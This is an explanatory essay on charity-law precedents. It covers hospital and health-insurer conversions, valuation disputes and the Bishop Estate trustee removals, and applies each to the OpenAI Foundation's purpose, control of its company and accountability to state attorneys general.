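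### A hospital corporation that preferred clinics

Queen of Angels Hospital was a nonprofit corporation that had run a hospital in Los Angeles since 1927, with the help of an order of Franciscan sisters. In 1971, when the corporation was in financial difficulty, it leased the hospital to a company called W.D.C. Services for 25 years, with options for 20 more. The minimum rent was $800,000 a year for the first two years and $1 million a year after that. The corporation kept its outpatient clinic and planned to use much of the rent to open more clinics, which would treat poor people for free.

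California's attorney general, Evelle Younger, objected that this would abandon the corporation's purpose. The corporation asked the trial court to rule that the lease was valid, and won. The California Court of Appeal reversed in 1977 in *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger*, with an opinion by Presiding Justice Kaus.

No donor had signed a trust deed, and the corporation owned the hospital outright, but Kaus held that this made no difference. Under earlier California decisions, a corporation organized solely for charity holds all its assets in trust for the purposes stated in its articles of incorporation, even if donors didn't specify how to use their gifts.

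Kaus then had to decide what the corporation's purpose was. The corporation pointed out that its articles listed several, including medical treatment "of every kind and character" and "acts of Christian charity", and argued that clinics would serve these two. Kaus read the list as a whole. The corporation's name described a hospital, the first clause began and ended with running one, and another clause assumed that the hospital would keep producing revenue, while no clause mentioned clinics.

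The corporation's conduct supported the same conclusion. It had run a hospital continuously for 44 years, told the tax authorities that this was its business, and asked the public for money for the hospital. Its clinic had always been inside the hospital and had used its resources.

Kaus accepted that clinics might be just as worthy as a hospital, and that the corporation could spend some of its assets and income on them. But it could not abandon its main purpose, which was running a hospital. If it did, its assets would go to the successors named in its articles, starting with a hospital in Santa Barbara. He relied on *Holt*, a decision from thirteen years earlier that the attorney general's office was also using to defend the charity's purpose. In *Holt*, the Supreme Court of California had rejected the attorney general's view that a college could change its purpose because the new one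 was good for the public.

The court also struck down a plan to pay $200 a month to every sister over 70 in the order. The order had claimed $16 million for the sisters' past work, and the corporation had settled the claim by promising these pensions, which would cost $309,600 in the first year. But the sisters had donated any work beyond what the hospital paid for at the time, and the pensions would go even to sisters who had never worked there. Because the corporation owed nothing, its good faith in settling the claim did not make the plan valid.

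The ruling on the lease was strict, since patients would still have had a hospital in the same building and the corporation might have struggled to keep running it. But the corporation had argued that its articles already allowed the change, not that running a hospital had become impracticable. A cy-près petition might have had a better chance with evidence of financial distress like Fisk's.

### Shares that soar for a purpose without limits

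Like Buck's trustees, the OpenAI Foundation holds shares in one company that could multiply in value. But its purpose, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, has no county line. Suppose the Foundation spent 5% of its original $130 billion stake each year. Shared among roughly 8 billion people, that would be

$6.5 billion / 8 billion ≈ $0.81 per person,

compared with $132 in Marin. If its shares rose as much as Belridge's did, the figure would still be less than $18. A court could hardly find that the Foundation had more money than its purpose could absorb, even though a soaring endowment is the example of possible waste that *Restricted Charitable Gifts* offers.

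The purpose is also unlikely to become impossible to achieve. If OpenAI lost its lead to a competitor, the Foundation could pay for safety research on the competitor's systems, because its purpose does not depend on who builds AGI. If AGI had already arrived, someone would still need to make sure people benefited from it. Cy-près might matter if researchers proved AGI could not be built, but even then a judge could probably approve a similar purpose, such as making other advanced AI beneficial.

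A narrower dispute could arise over early donations. If a court held that money given before 2020 remained tied to the original purpose, which included open-source technology, OpenAI might ask for cy-près, arguing that publishing its most powerful models had become dangerous.

A broad purpose therefore protects the Foundation's directors from the trouble that Buck's trustees faced, but it also removes a check on them. Directors can adopt a new program by vote if it fits the existing purpose, whereas trustees who need cy-près must justify the change to a judge, with the attorney general as a party. The Foundation's memorandum of understanding with California requires notice before the company's mission changes, but not before the Foundation reinterprets its own.

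An attorney general objecting to such a program would have to prove that it fell outside the purpose or that the directors had breached their duties. Courts give charities considerable discretion in such disputes. Brody (2004) cites a federal appeals decision about the March of Dimes, the annual campaign that raised money to fight polio. The court refused to infer from the campaign's publicity that donors had restricted the charity to its existing methods, at least while local polio patients still received proper care.

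### From research to grants

OpenAI began as a nonprofit research laboratory. It now has a company to do the research and a Foundation that has pledged $25 billion to health and "AI resilience". A critic could say that the charity, like the one in *Queen of Angels*, has handed its main work to a business and is spending the proceeds on other good causes.

The comparison has some force. Kaus looked at the charity's name, its history and what it had told the public, and OpenAI's nonprofit spent its early years doing research and raising money for it. In its May 2025 reply to the petition against its restructuring, OpenAI quoted its charter as saying that it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective, which is hard to reconcile with a charity that only makes grants. If the Foundation had abandoned its purpose, Kaus's reasoning that a charity must keep its purpose or lose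 its assets would support moving the Foundation's property to other charities, as the petitioners wanted. The San Francisco Foundation, one of the petition's leaders, had been on the other side of this kind of argument in 1986.

The counterargument is that Queen of Angels' articles named an activity, running a hospital, while the Foundation's purpose names a result and leaves the method open. Research and grants are both ways of pursuing that result, and grants were part of the plan from the start, since the 2015 certificate mentioned funding research. In its May 2025 reply, OpenAI also pointed to $50 million it had already committed to research grants, computing and access to its models for universities and other institutions. It had set up a commission, whose members included the labor leader Dolores Huerta, to advise on the nonprofit's charitable work.

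The Foundation could also argue that it has kept control, unlike Queen of Angels, which gave up running its hospital for at least 25 years and would have become a landlord that also ran clinics. The Foundation still appoints the company's directors, and its safety committee can halt a release. The Foundation's directors could therefore tell a court that its main work now is overseeing how OpenAI builds AGI, and that the grants are an addition. Kaus allowed that kind of addition as long as the hospital stayed open.

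This reply is enough to defeat the claim that making grants itself changes a charity's purpose. A Delaware judge would be even less likely to accept the claim, because *Oberly* gives charitable corporations more flexibility than trusts. But the reply works only if the Foundation actually exercises oversight. If it surrendered its Class N stock or never used it, its case would be much more like Queen of Angels.

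Individual grants could also fall outside the purpose. A program to detect pathogens designed with AI clearly serves it, as does work to make AI-designed medicines available in poor countries. An ordinary hospital wing is harder to justify, because its only connection to AI is the source of the money. An argument that AI benefits humanity whenever the directors spend that money well would permit any charitable grant, and it would fail for the same reason as the plan in Los Angeles, where using rent from a hospital to fund a clinic did not count as running a hospital.

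## Nonprofit health insurers that became companies: pricing the charity's share

In the 1980s and 1990s, many nonprofit health insurers wanted to become ordinary companies while continuing the same work, unlike Queen of Angels Hospital, which wanted to keep its property and change its work. Somebody therefore had to decide how much should go to charity. The pace of these conversions picked up after 1994, when the national association of Blue Cross and Blue Shield plans first let for-profit companies own its members, according to Governing's *Stinging the Blues*. These plans dated from the 1930s and had long received tax breaks in return for covering people regardless of their health.

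Regulators came to expect a converting insurer to hand its full value to a charitable foundation. Their arguments over that value are the closest precedent for the 2025 talks about OpenAI. But unlike the insurers' charities, which gave up their businesses, OpenAI's nonprofit kept control of its company.

### Health Net: the managers as buyers

Health Net was California's second-largest health maintenance organization (HMO), an insurer that provides care through particular doctors and hospitals for a flat fee. In March 1991 its managers asked the state's Department of Corporations to let them convert it to a for-profit company and take control. They proposed giving a new foundation $108 million, the value that the accounting firm Ernst & Young had calculated under the department's guidelines. Health Net had earned $42.6 million the year before, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Health Net's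 Plan to Shed Nonprofit Status Under Fire*, so the price was about two and a half times its annual profit. That year may have been unusually good, since the HMO had lost $60 million in 1987 and 1988.

The 32 managers would put in $1.5 million of the $108 million. Health Net would pay the rest over 15 years, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Buyout Team Resists Offers for Health Net*. Most of the charity's payment would therefore have come from the future earnings of the business it was selling.

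Slow payment also makes a price smaller than it looks. Suppose Health Net paid $15 million at once and the other $93 million in 15 equal yearly installments of $6.2 million, without interest. If money can earn 8% a year elsewhere, $1 a year for 15 years is worth $8.56 today, so the offer was worth

$15 million + (8.56 × $6.2 million) ≈ $68 million.

Consumers Union, which publishes Consumer Reports, objected that even $108 million was far too low, and later bids supported that objection. The hospital operator Humana offered $225 million, an investor group called Shamrock $200 million and Pacific Mutual $135 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Health Net Receives Another Buyout Offer*. A revised valuation of $127 million was still below all three bids, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Agency Chief Tackles New Job, HMO Buyout Plan* (1991).

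Thomas Sayles, the state's commissioner of corporations, let the managers win control, but on much better terms for the charity. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that the foundation would get $75 million immediately, $225 million plus interest over 15 years, and 80% of the shares. The managers paid $1.5 million for the other 20%, which carried all the votes.

Health Net's conversion is known as a giveaway because of the earlier terms. The Maryland Insurance Administration (2003) cited the conversion as an example of insiders enriching themselves, because the board had accepted $127 million for a company that the investment bank Salomon Brothers valued at $250 million to $300 million. Under the terms Sayles approved, the fixed payments alone reached the top of that range.

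At $1.5 million for 20%, the foundation's 80% of the shares was worth $6 million, a small addition to $300 million. After Health Net's later mergers, the foundation's assets grew from about $350 million to more than $1 billion, according to Grantmakers In Health. The managers would have owned all of those shares under their first plan.

Sayles could insist on better terms because Health Net needed his approval. In 1985, California's attorney general had sued another HMO, FHP, whose managers were buying it at a valuation of $38.6 million. The office argued that the price was much too low, but the conversion went through.

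### Blue Cross of California: a conversion that supposedly wasn't one

In 1993 Blue Cross of California moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint Health Networks. Blue Cross sold some of WellPoint's shares to the public for $517 million and kept 80%. It had planned stock options for its managers but dropped them after talks with the Department of Corporations, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). The department approved the restructuring without requiring any payment to charity.

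Blue Cross maintained that it owed nothing to charity. As the company history *WellPoint Health Networks Inc* explains, the nonprofit had not converted. It still controlled its for-profit subsidiary, and California law had no rule for that arrangement.

Gary Mendoza, the next commissioner, reopened the question. In May 1994 Blue Cross offered 22.5% of its WellPoint shares to a foundation, and later that month it promised $100 million in donations, the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported. Those shares would have been worth perhaps $700 million at 1996 values, so Mendoza's persistence more than quadrupled what charity received, to a final $3.2 billion. Most accounts of the case overstate his achievement by comparing the $3.2 billion with the $100 million.

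His department licensed health plans under the Knox-Keene Act of 1975, so Blue Cross needed its consent and Mendoza did not have to sue. Governing also credits the company's political mistakes, including insulting a leading legislator and annoying Governor Pete Wilson. The law has since become more explicit. Under the text in Justia's *2017 California Code* (2017), the regulator cannot approve a conversion until it finds that the plan is setting aside its fair market value for charity.

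In 1996 Blue Cross and WellPoint agreed to a deal they called a recapitalization, the term OpenAI later used for its own restructuring. WellPoint would pay every shareholder $10 a share in cash, and Blue Cross had to dedicate its entire 80% stake to charity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *WellPoint Announces Recapitalization Plan* (1996). Charity therefore received 80% of the cash as well as the shares. The money endowed two new foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation, with more than $3.2 billion in total.

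Having two foundations helped with the federal tax limit that had forced the Kirby Foundation to part with most of its Alleghany stock. The California HealthCare Foundation's different tax status exempted it from the limit, so it could hold the WellPoint shares, sell them gradually and pass most of the proceeds to the Endowment. Until the shares were sold, agreements with WellPoint restricted how the foundation voted them.

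In both Blue Cross's 1993 restructuring and OpenAI's in 2019, a nonprofit moved its work into a for-profit subsidiary that it controlled, then let in investors. OpenAI told its petitioners that the nonprofit was not converting, as Blue Cross had argued before it conceded. OpenAI's argument that the health cases relied on health statutes was stronger, because no California agency has licensing power over AI developers that would let it withhold consent until a charity gets a fair price, so the attorneys general would have had to go to court.

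Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Missouri moved about 80% of its business into a for-profit subsidiary with the regulators' permission. When the regulators realized that they had secured nothing for charity and tried to recover the charity's share, the insurer sued the insurance commissioner and the attorney general. Governing reports that the insurer lost and that, under a settlement, a new foundation received stock later worth about $400 million. The case doesn't bind courts in California or Delaware, but it shows that officials who allow a restructuring may still be able to challenge it later.

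### CareFirst: a regulator who refused

By 2002 WellPoint was buying other Blue Cross plans. It agreed to pay $1.3 billion for CareFirst, which ran nonprofit plans in Maryland, Delaware and the District of Columbia. Steven Larsen, Maryland's insurance commissioner, heard more than 100 hours of testimony and obtained ten expert reports. In March 2003 he rejected the sale.

Maryland's conversion statute barred approval unless the parties had taken appropriate steps to:

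1. safeguard the value of the charity's assets;
2. send their fair value to the state's health care foundation;
3. keep any of those assets from reaching directors or officers; and
4. prevent directors and officers from profiting from the deal, except through pay for continued work.

The companies had to prove each point, whereas an attorney general who sues a charity's directors usually has the burden of proof.

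Larsen found WellPoint's improved offer of $1.37 billion too low. His advisers at the investment firm Blackstone put the minimum fair value at $1.45 billion to $1.65 billion, at least $80 million more than the offer. A Maryland General Assembly note cites higher independent estimates of $1.7 billion to $1.8 billion.

Larsen also thought CareFirst's auction had held the price down. The board did not get a valuation before inviting bids. A rival insurer, Trigon, opened with a higher bid than WellPoint, but CareFirst encouraged only WellPoint to raise its price. Once the two bids matched, negotiations turned to board seats, jobs and executives' pay. An investment bank then advised the board that the price was fair. The bank stood to earn $13 million, most of it only if the sale closed.

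The bonuses caused more public anger. The original deal gave executives $68 million that WellPoint admitted it would otherwise have paid for the company. Insurance Journal's *Former Md. Insurance Chief Picked to Head Public Utilities Panel* (2007) puts the full package of bonuses and other incentives at $119.6 million. The companies later removed some payments and raised the price by $70 million, but they kept retention bonuses for executives who stayed for two years after the merger. Larsen ruled that these bonuses broke the fourth condition, because the executives were already earning full salaries for their work and would get the extra money only if the sale went ahead.

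In assessing the public interest, Larsen also found that the directors had not considered how a sale would affect CareFirst's mission. Its founding documents committed it to offering insurance at "minimum cost and expense". WellPoint refused to share its pricing and underwriting practices, so Larsen could not tell whether care would become harder to get, and he counted the refusal against the companies.

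CareFirst also argued that it needed access to the stock market to compete. Community Catalyst, an advocacy group that had helped local opponents of the sale, noted in *Analyzing the CareFirst Decision* (2003) that even CareFirst's own experts thought it could pay for its planned spending. OpenAI's version of this argument was stronger because developing frontier AI cost far more than OpenAI was earning.

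WellPoint chose not to appeal (ThinkAdvisor, *WellPoint Gives Up on CareFirst Deal*, 2003). Maryland's legislature then banned CareFirst from converting for five years and replaced its board (Capital News Service, *Maryland, District Battle Over CareFirst's Future*, 2003).

### Finding the full market value

Fair market value is the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. It includes the value of a company's reputation, customers and prospects as well as the cash and buildings on its books. In August 2002, Blackstone estimated CareFirst's value in four ways.

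| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Future cash | Forecast the cash the business will produce and discount later years | $1.35–1.75 billion |
| Future cash plus shared savings | Add half of the improvements the buyer expects from the merger | $1.68–2.25 billion |
| Listed competitors | Apply the stock market's pricing of similar insurers, then add 20–30% for control | $1.38–1.89 billion |
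| Earlier takeovers | Apply the prices that buyers paid for similar insurers | $1.5–1.8 billion |

The valuation date matters as much as the method. Investors paid about 17.1 times yearly earnings for similar insurers in August 2002, but only 13.3 times in February 2003. An insurer earning $100 million a year would have fallen in value from $1.71 billion to $1.33 billion in those six months without any change in its business.

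Larsen regarded such formulas as a check on the price and thought only a real auction could establish it. But a seller's prior agreements can reduce what the charity gains from an auction. According to Community Catalyst's *Conversion and Preservation of Charitable Assets* (2004), Blue Cross of Colorado had agreed that if it accepted a higher bid than the insurer Anthem's, it would pay Anthem a $6 million fee plus half of the improvement on Anthem's price. A rival bid $20 million higher would have left the charity with only $4 million more.

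OpenAI's nonprofit never held an auction. Its directors had a good reason not to, since the highest bidder might have cared least about the mission. So the valuation depended on appraisers, who had to value an unusual claim in a company with few comparable peers. Larsen's office posted its expert reports and hearing transcripts online, whereas California and Delaware have kept their advisers' work private.

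### Payment for control

An ordinary share gives its owner part of the profits and almost no influence. Someone who buys the whole company can also replace its managers and change its strategy, and buyers usually pay extra for that. Blackstone therefore added a control premium of 20% to 30% to the value it derived from listed competitors' share prices. It added no premium to the takeover prices, which already included one.

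Suppose a charity owns 80% of a company whose shares are worth $1 billion at the stock market price, so its stake is worth $800 million. A buyer who wants control should pay 20% to 30% more, so the charity would lose $160 million to $240 million by selling at the market price.

In the Health Net deal, the managers received 20% of the shares and all the voting rights. The fixed payments to the foundation may have been high enough to cover the value of control, but the $1.5 million the managers paid clearly was not.

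OpenAI's nonprofit kept much of its control, so it had no claim to a full control premium, which would have been $100 billion to $150 billion on a $500 billion company. But it gave up its authority to run the whole business, which would have justified some payment. If the Foundation later surrendered its Class N stock, it would have a strong claim to payment for the control it had kept.

Insurance mergers would be a poor guide to the value of the Foundation's control. Buyers of insurers pay for control because they expect to raise profits, while the Foundation is supposed to use its control to protect the mission even when that lowers profits. The stock might be worth a great deal to investors because owning it would let them stop the Foundation from using its control that way.

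### Cash, shares and later gains

Cash is safe, and a new foundation can spend it immediately. Shares can collapse in value, but the foundation gains if the business turns out to be worth more than anyone acknowledged at the time of the sale.

Suppose a charity's business is worth $100 million when it converts, and any cash the charity receives doubles over the next ten years in ordinary investments.

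| What the charity takes | If the business grows to $500 million | If it shrinks to $20 million |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million in cash | $200 million | $200 million |
| Half cash, half shares | $350 million | $110 million |
| All shares | $500 million | $20 million |

If the business gains $400 million, a charity that took cash gains $100 million and misses three-quarters of the rise.

A later rise in the share price doesn't prove that the original price was unfair. WellPoint's share price had roughly tripled by the time Governing wrote about it, but new managers and acquisitions may explain part of the increase. Still, managers who propose a price know more about the business than any regulator, and they may also be the buyers, as they were at Health Net. Holding shares helps protect the charity, because if the managers set the price too low, it recovers part of the difference as an owner.

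Maryland's legislature preferred certainty and required WellPoint to pay for CareFirst entirely in cash. The foundation receiving the money could still have ended up with less, because it would have had to compensate WellPoint if the tax authorities ever decided that the deal was taxable. CareFirst's lawyers thought that could cost $100 million to $125 million, or 7% to 9% of the price. WellPoint would contribute only $5 million toward insurance against it.

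The OpenAI Foundation took shares and a warrant rather than cash, so it avoided the worst mistake of the early conversions, a low fixed price. Blue Cross's 80% stake in WellPoint was much larger than the Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI because Blue Cross had built WellPoint's business before outside shareholders arrived, while investors had supplied nearly all of OpenAI's capital. Almost everything the Foundation owns now depends on one company, a risk that California's health foundations reduced by selling shares.

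### Who gets the money

Getting full price for a nonprofit insurer does little for its charitable purpose if the money goes to other uses. Virginia's attorney general negotiated $175 million from the state's Blue Cross plan, but the state put it into its general fund. In Wisconsin, the plan gave $250 million to two medical schools, with the attorney general's early support, instead of endowing an independent health foundation. Maryland had a foundation ready to receive CareFirst's money, but the legislature would have decided how to spend it, and Larsen's consultants warned that this left unclear who was in charge.

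California took more care with Blue Cross. The department hired consultants to advise on the valuation and on the new foundations' missions and governance, and a group of executive search firms helped choose the California Endowment's board.

The existing nonprofit kept the stake in OpenAI, although Public Citizen had wanted it to go to new, independent charities. Such charities would have separated the money from OpenAI's management, as the health foundations did in California. But those foundations could be fully independent of the insurers because nobody expected them to supervise one, whereas the Foundation is supposed to oversee OpenAI.

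## The Bishop Estate: an attorney general takes on one of the richest American charities

Margery Bronster, Hawaii's attorney general from 1995 to 1999, had to persuade a court to remove the trustees of the Bishop Estate, a charitable trust worth about $10 billion. She had no power to refuse to approve a deal, as the officials who made health insurers pay charities a fair price did. All five trustees had left office by 7 May 1999, nine days after the state senate refused to give Bronster another term.

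### Land, Goldman Sachs and one school system

Princess Bernice Pauahi Bishop was the last descendant of Kamehameha the Great, Hawaii's first king. She left her trustees roughly a tenth of the kingdom's land, including all of Waikiki, according to *Overview of the Bishop Estate Controversy* (1998). Her will required them to build two schools, one for boys and one for girls, and spend the trust's annual income on them. These became the Kamehameha Schools. By 1998 the estate owned 11% of the investment bank Goldman Sachs, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *In Unusual Move, Hawaii Seeks to Remove Trustees of Embattled Bishop Estate*.

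The will set the number of trustees at five and let a majority of the justices of Hawaii's Supreme Court fill vacancies. *Master's Report on the Petition for the Establishment of a Procedure* (Matsubara, 1999) cites a 1917 ruling that the justices made these appointments as individuals, not as a court. But the same five justices also decided the estate's cases, including at least 18 in 13 years.

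*Broken Trust* (King, Kekumano and colleagues, 1997), the newspaper essay that set off the state's investigation, said politics influenced the justices' choice of trustees. Trustee Henry Peters had been speaker of the state house, and Richard Wong had been president of the senate. In 1994 the justices asked a panel of community leaders to suggest a new trustee. According to the essay, they rejected the panel's list because it left out Governor John Waihee, who had appointed all the justices. They chose Waihee's friend Gerard Jervis instead. The other two trustees were Lokelani Lindsey, a former school superintendent, and Oswald Stender, who had run another large Hawaiian estate.

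Bishop's will doesn't mention pay. State law capped trustees' commissions at a percentage of the trust's income, so the cap rose with the estate's income. In the three years before the essay, the trustees received an average of $900,000 each per year, or $4.5 million together. The investment losses were much larger. In one fiscal year the estate recorded $44 million in write-offs and reserves for troubled investments, equal to more than half of the $84 million it spent on education and other charitable work.

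Some of the losses involved conflicts of interest. In 1989 the trustees personally put more than $2 million into a Texas methane venture in which the estate eventually invested $85 million. The estate's lawyer expected it to recover at most $20 million. When the estate later sold a golf course to the club's members, Peters, who was a member, negotiated for the buyers.

### Why officials had left the trustees alone

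No Hawaii attorney general had ever sued to remove or punish a Bishop Estate trustee. Although Hawaii had no statute on the attorney general's power over charitable trusts, the common law supplied it, so the law was not the main obstacle. Bronster listed the available remedies, including subpoenas, injunctions and petitions to remove trustees, in her first report on the case, which the Honolulu Star-Bulletin reproduced in *Bronster releases preliminary report* (1997). She also cited a 1985 decision in which the state's high court criticized both the trustees and the attorney general for not bringing their concerns to court promptly.

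The political obstacles were larger. Hawaii's governor appoints the attorney general, and two of the trustees had led the legislature that confirmed those appointments and set the office's budget. An attorney general who sued the trustees could expect an appeal to the justices who had chosen them. Those justices might also have been personally liable for choosing carelessly, so they had a reason to hope the trustees had done nothing wrong.

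The probate court regularly appointed a master, a lawyer who reviews a trust's accounts and reports to the judge. Masters told the trustees in 1992, 1993 and 1995 to adopt a long-term plan, but the trustees never did. James Duffy, who wrote two of those reports, said there was a feeling that the trustees could "simply outlast any master". Samuel King and Randall Roth, who co-wrote the essay, later wrote a history of the case. According to the Honolulu Star-Bulletin's *Legacy Betrayed* (2006), they found that some people responsible for oversight had submitted fawning reports, and that the justices refused to cooperate with Bronster's investigation.

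The estate also never asked the public for money, so it had no donors to lose. Pressure finally came in 1997, when students, parents, alumni and teachers protested about how the trustees, especially Lindsey, were running the estate's schools.

### From an essay to a petition

The Honolulu Star-Bulletin published *Broken Trust* on 9 August 1997. Its five authors were hard to dismiss as troublemakers: a federal judge, a retired state appeals judge, a Catholic priest who chaired another Hawaiian trust, a former principal of the Kamehameha girls' school and a professor of trust law. Three days later Governor Ben Cayetano ordered Bronster to investigate.

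In December 1997 four of the five justices announced that they would stop choosing trustees. The same month, Stender and Jervis asked a court to remove Lindsey, their fellow trustee.

Colbert Matsumoto, then the court's master, harshly criticized the estate's management in 1998. He found that the trustees had held back more than $350 million of income that the will required them to spend on the schools, about four years' worth of the estate's charitable spending. On 10 September, Bronster filed a 58-page petition to remove Peters, Wong and Lindsey permanently. Daysog (1998) reported in *Bronster* that she alleged Peters and Wong had taken kickbacks from a land deal involving Wong's brother-in-law. She separately asked for the temporary removal of Peters, Wong, Lindsey and Jervis.

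Each trustee had been running part of the estate as a "lead trustee". The trustees then agreed in writing with Bronster and Matsumoto to end that system and hire a chief executive within 180 days, and the court turned the agreement into an order in October 1998. They missed the deadline of 31 March 1999, which later hurt them.

### The federal ultimatum

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had begun auditing the estate before the essay appeared. A charity can lose its federal tax exemption if its earnings enrich insiders. In January 1999 the IRS sent the estate a list of proposed adjustments, many of which concerned the trustees' own conduct.

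In February, probate judge Kevin Chang barred all five trustees from dealing with the IRS audit and appointed five substitutes for that task. Otherwise the trustees would have decided how the estate should respond to a demand for their own removal. Chang saw that in answering the IRS they would be defending themselves as well as the estate.

That demand came in April, when the IRS told the substitutes that it would negotiate a quick settlement only if all five trustees resigned or a court removed them. Without a "clear signal" of progress, it would start revoking the exemption. The substitutes later estimated that revocation would cost the estate $750 million, according to the Honolulu Star-Bulletin (1999).

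On 7 May Chang removed Peters, Wong, Lindsey and Jervis, and accepted Stender's offer to step aside. Chang (1999), in *Order Regarding Order to Show Cause Regarding Special Purpose Trustees' Report*, gave two grounds:

1. By refusing to resign, the four had put the estate's tax exemption at risk, which was itself a breach of duty.
2. They had knowingly missed the court's deadline for a new management system.

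The removals were temporary, and the trustees kept the right to a full hearing on the evidence. All had resigned permanently by the following spring. The estate kept its tax exemption and agreed to pay the IRS $9 million, down from an initial bill of $65 million, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Bishop Estate to Pay IRS $9-Million but Retain Its Tax-Exempt Status*.

### Which pressure decided the outcome

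| Who applied the pressure | What they did | What it had achieved by 7 May 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Two fellow trustees | Sued to remove Lindsey | Her permanent removal on 6 May, after a five-month trial |
| The attorney general | Petitioned to remove four trustees temporarily and three permanently | No ruling yet |
| The court's master, with the attorney general | Negotiated the deadline for a chief executive | The second ground for Chang's order |
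| The IRS | Threatened to revoke the tax exemption | The first and more urgent ground |

The IRS determined when the trustees left, but it could not remove them itself. It needed a state judge who was already supervising the estate and substitute trustees who were free to negotiate. Both were available because of the essay and the case that Bronster and Matsumoto had spent almost two years building in the state courts.

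Bronster's petitions would probably have worked eventually. After a five-week trial, Judge Colleen Hirai concluded on 30 August that the attorney general's office would likely win a permanent removal case, the Honolulu Star-Bulletin (1999) reported. But Bronster had asked for temporary removal, which is supposed to be a quick remedy, almost a year earlier.

The federal threat worked faster partly because it was crude. Revoking the tax exemption would have taken money from the schools rather than the trustees, and Chang didn't have to decide whether the trustees had done what the IRS suspected. By his reasoning, an honest trustee facing the same demand might also have had to resign.

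In 1996, Congress had passed a law that lets the IRS make insiders repay excessive compensation without revoking a charity's exemption. The trustees had spent the estate's money lobbying against that law. *Broken Trust* warned that the lobbying could backfire, because without a lesser penalty the IRS might have to revoke the estate's exemption.

Removing the trustees was easier than recovering money from them. Bronster had sought up to $200 million, but in 2000 the estate's insurer agreed to settle the state's claims for $25 million, according to Greene's *Insurer to Pay $25-Million to Settle Dispute in Hawaii* (2000). King and Roth complain that the settlement sealed the files and required nothing from the former trustees or their lawyers.

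The trustees had also used the charity's money to fight the case. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Ousted Trustees Should Repay $5-Million to Hawaiian Trust, Report Says* quotes a scathing review of their legal bills. The review described a plan to raise so many objections that "the opposition would be overwhelmed and would choose to give up".

### What it cost the attorney general

Senators rejected Bronster by 14 votes to 11 on 28 April 1999, although their Judiciary Committee had recommended her. It is still debatable whether they were punishing her for the investigation.

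Opponents gave other reasons, which the Hawaii Senate's *Senate Journal* (1999) records. They complained of slow legal opinions, quarrels with other departments and too little help for special-education teachers. Three of them suggested keeping her on as special counsel for the Bishop Estate case, which would be odd if they wanted to protect the trustees, though the role would have given her less authority. Governor Cayetano blamed a leadership fight in the senate and a public employees' union, which denied trying to defeat her.

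Other evidence points toward the estate. The Hawaii Senate committee's report, *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 1805* (1999), notes that testimony against Bronster was largely about the Bishop Estate. Senator Marshall Ige voted no even though he was a target of her investigation. She alleged that the estate had paid an $18,261 campaign debt for him through false billing, and he denied knowing about it. Gima (1999) pointed out in *Senate ousts Bronster* that his vote did not decide the result, since she would still have lost 13 to 11 without it. Bronster blamed Peters and Wong, but the senate's president called such claims "absurd".

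An attorney general who advises every state department will always annoy some of them. Legislators who want to punish an attorney general for an investigation can therefore usually find another reason, and those with honest complaints will look as if they are retaliating. Either way, the next attorney general may draw the lesson that Senator Matt Matsunaga warned of before the vote, that those who pursue the politically powerful "will pay with their jobs".

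Cayetano kept the investigation of the trustees going after Bronster's defeat, and two of her deputies were in Chang's courtroom for the hearing on 7 May. Hawaii's attorney general also set up a permanent group to regulate charities, according to the Hawaii Department of the Attorney General's *20 Years Ago, Bishop Estate Scandal Led to Strict Charities Oversight* (2017). A critic of Bronster's, writing in the Honolulu Star-Bulletin (1999), put the state's spending on the investigation at more than $7 million.

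### The trustees' defense

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Shaken Trust*, Wong argued that court-appointed masters had reviewed the estate's finances for years and had resolved many of the claims. The masters had done the reviews, but the problems remained because the trustees had ignored their main recommendations. The trustees had a better defense of their pay, because the legislature had set the commission schedule. Peters said he had withdrawn from the estate's side of the golf course sale, but this is a weak defense because a trustee shouldn't bargain against his own trust.

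A judge removed Lindsey after hearing five months of evidence. Her spokesman had portrayed her as a whistleblower whose questions made people uncomfortable, and had said Stender and Jervis were just as responsible for the schools.

The criminal cases went better for the trustees. *Trustees Wong, Lindsey pledge to fight ouster* (Daysog, 1998) reports that Wong called the kickback allegation "a lie". In June 1999 a judge dismissed his indictment, citing prosecutorial misconduct and a lack of probable cause. The courts also dismissed an indictment of Peters, but prosecutors obtained a new one in August. These rulings support the complaint that Bronster's office had been overzealous, but they don't undermine the civil case, in which the state had less to prove.

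Wong and Peters also told Chang that new trustees would need at least a year to understand the estate and would lose the goodwill the old board had built with investors. Chang answered that the disruption would be temporary and that the staff could manage. After the February ruling, William McCorriston, a lawyer for the trustees, said Hawaii had one system of justice for the trustees and another for everyone else, according to the Honolulu Star-Bulletin (1999).

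### What carries over to the OpenAI Foundation

The missed deadline is the most useful precedent. Chang only had to decide whether the trustees had hired a chief executive by the agreed date, not whether they had managed the estate well. Several of the OpenAI Foundation's promises to California are specific enough to be checked the same way, such as its promise to have two directors who do not sit on the company's board. But the Bishop trustees' promise was also a court order, so Chang could penalize them as soon as they broke it. California would have to sue first to enforce the Foundation's promises. If the state settles its current case against OpenAI, it could ask the judge to make the terms a court order.

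The case also shows the value of dissenters on a board. Stender and Jervis knew what was happening inside the estate, had the right to sue and won the first permanent removal of a trustee. Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, the two Foundation directors without company seats, are in a similar position. Having outsiders appoint the board is a weaker safeguard on its own, since Hawaii's supreme court justices chose the Bishop trustees and the choices were still political.

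Removing directors would be harder at the Foundation. Chang applied the strict standard for trustees, whereas Delaware judges apply the more lenient corporate standard to a charity like the Foundation. The Bishop case also involved personal gain, and the trustees had plainly failed to spend income. A case about the Foundation might depend on whether its directors had been careful enough about AI safety, and informed people disagree about that.

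The Bishop Estate was only a minority investor in Goldman Sachs, which could operate as usual whoever ran the estate. But nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also help run OpenAI. Removing them could unsettle the company and reduce the value of nearly everything the Foundation owns, so a judge would have to take warnings of disruption more seriously than Chang did.

California's and Delaware's attorneys general are less politically vulnerable than Bronster was. Voters elect them, so no senate can refuse to confirm them, and if one lost office or interest, the other could continue. But a rich company can still oppose them at elections. OpenAI could also seek California's consent to move its headquarters, which gives it a form of influence that the Bishop Estate lacked because the estate's land tied it to Hawaii.

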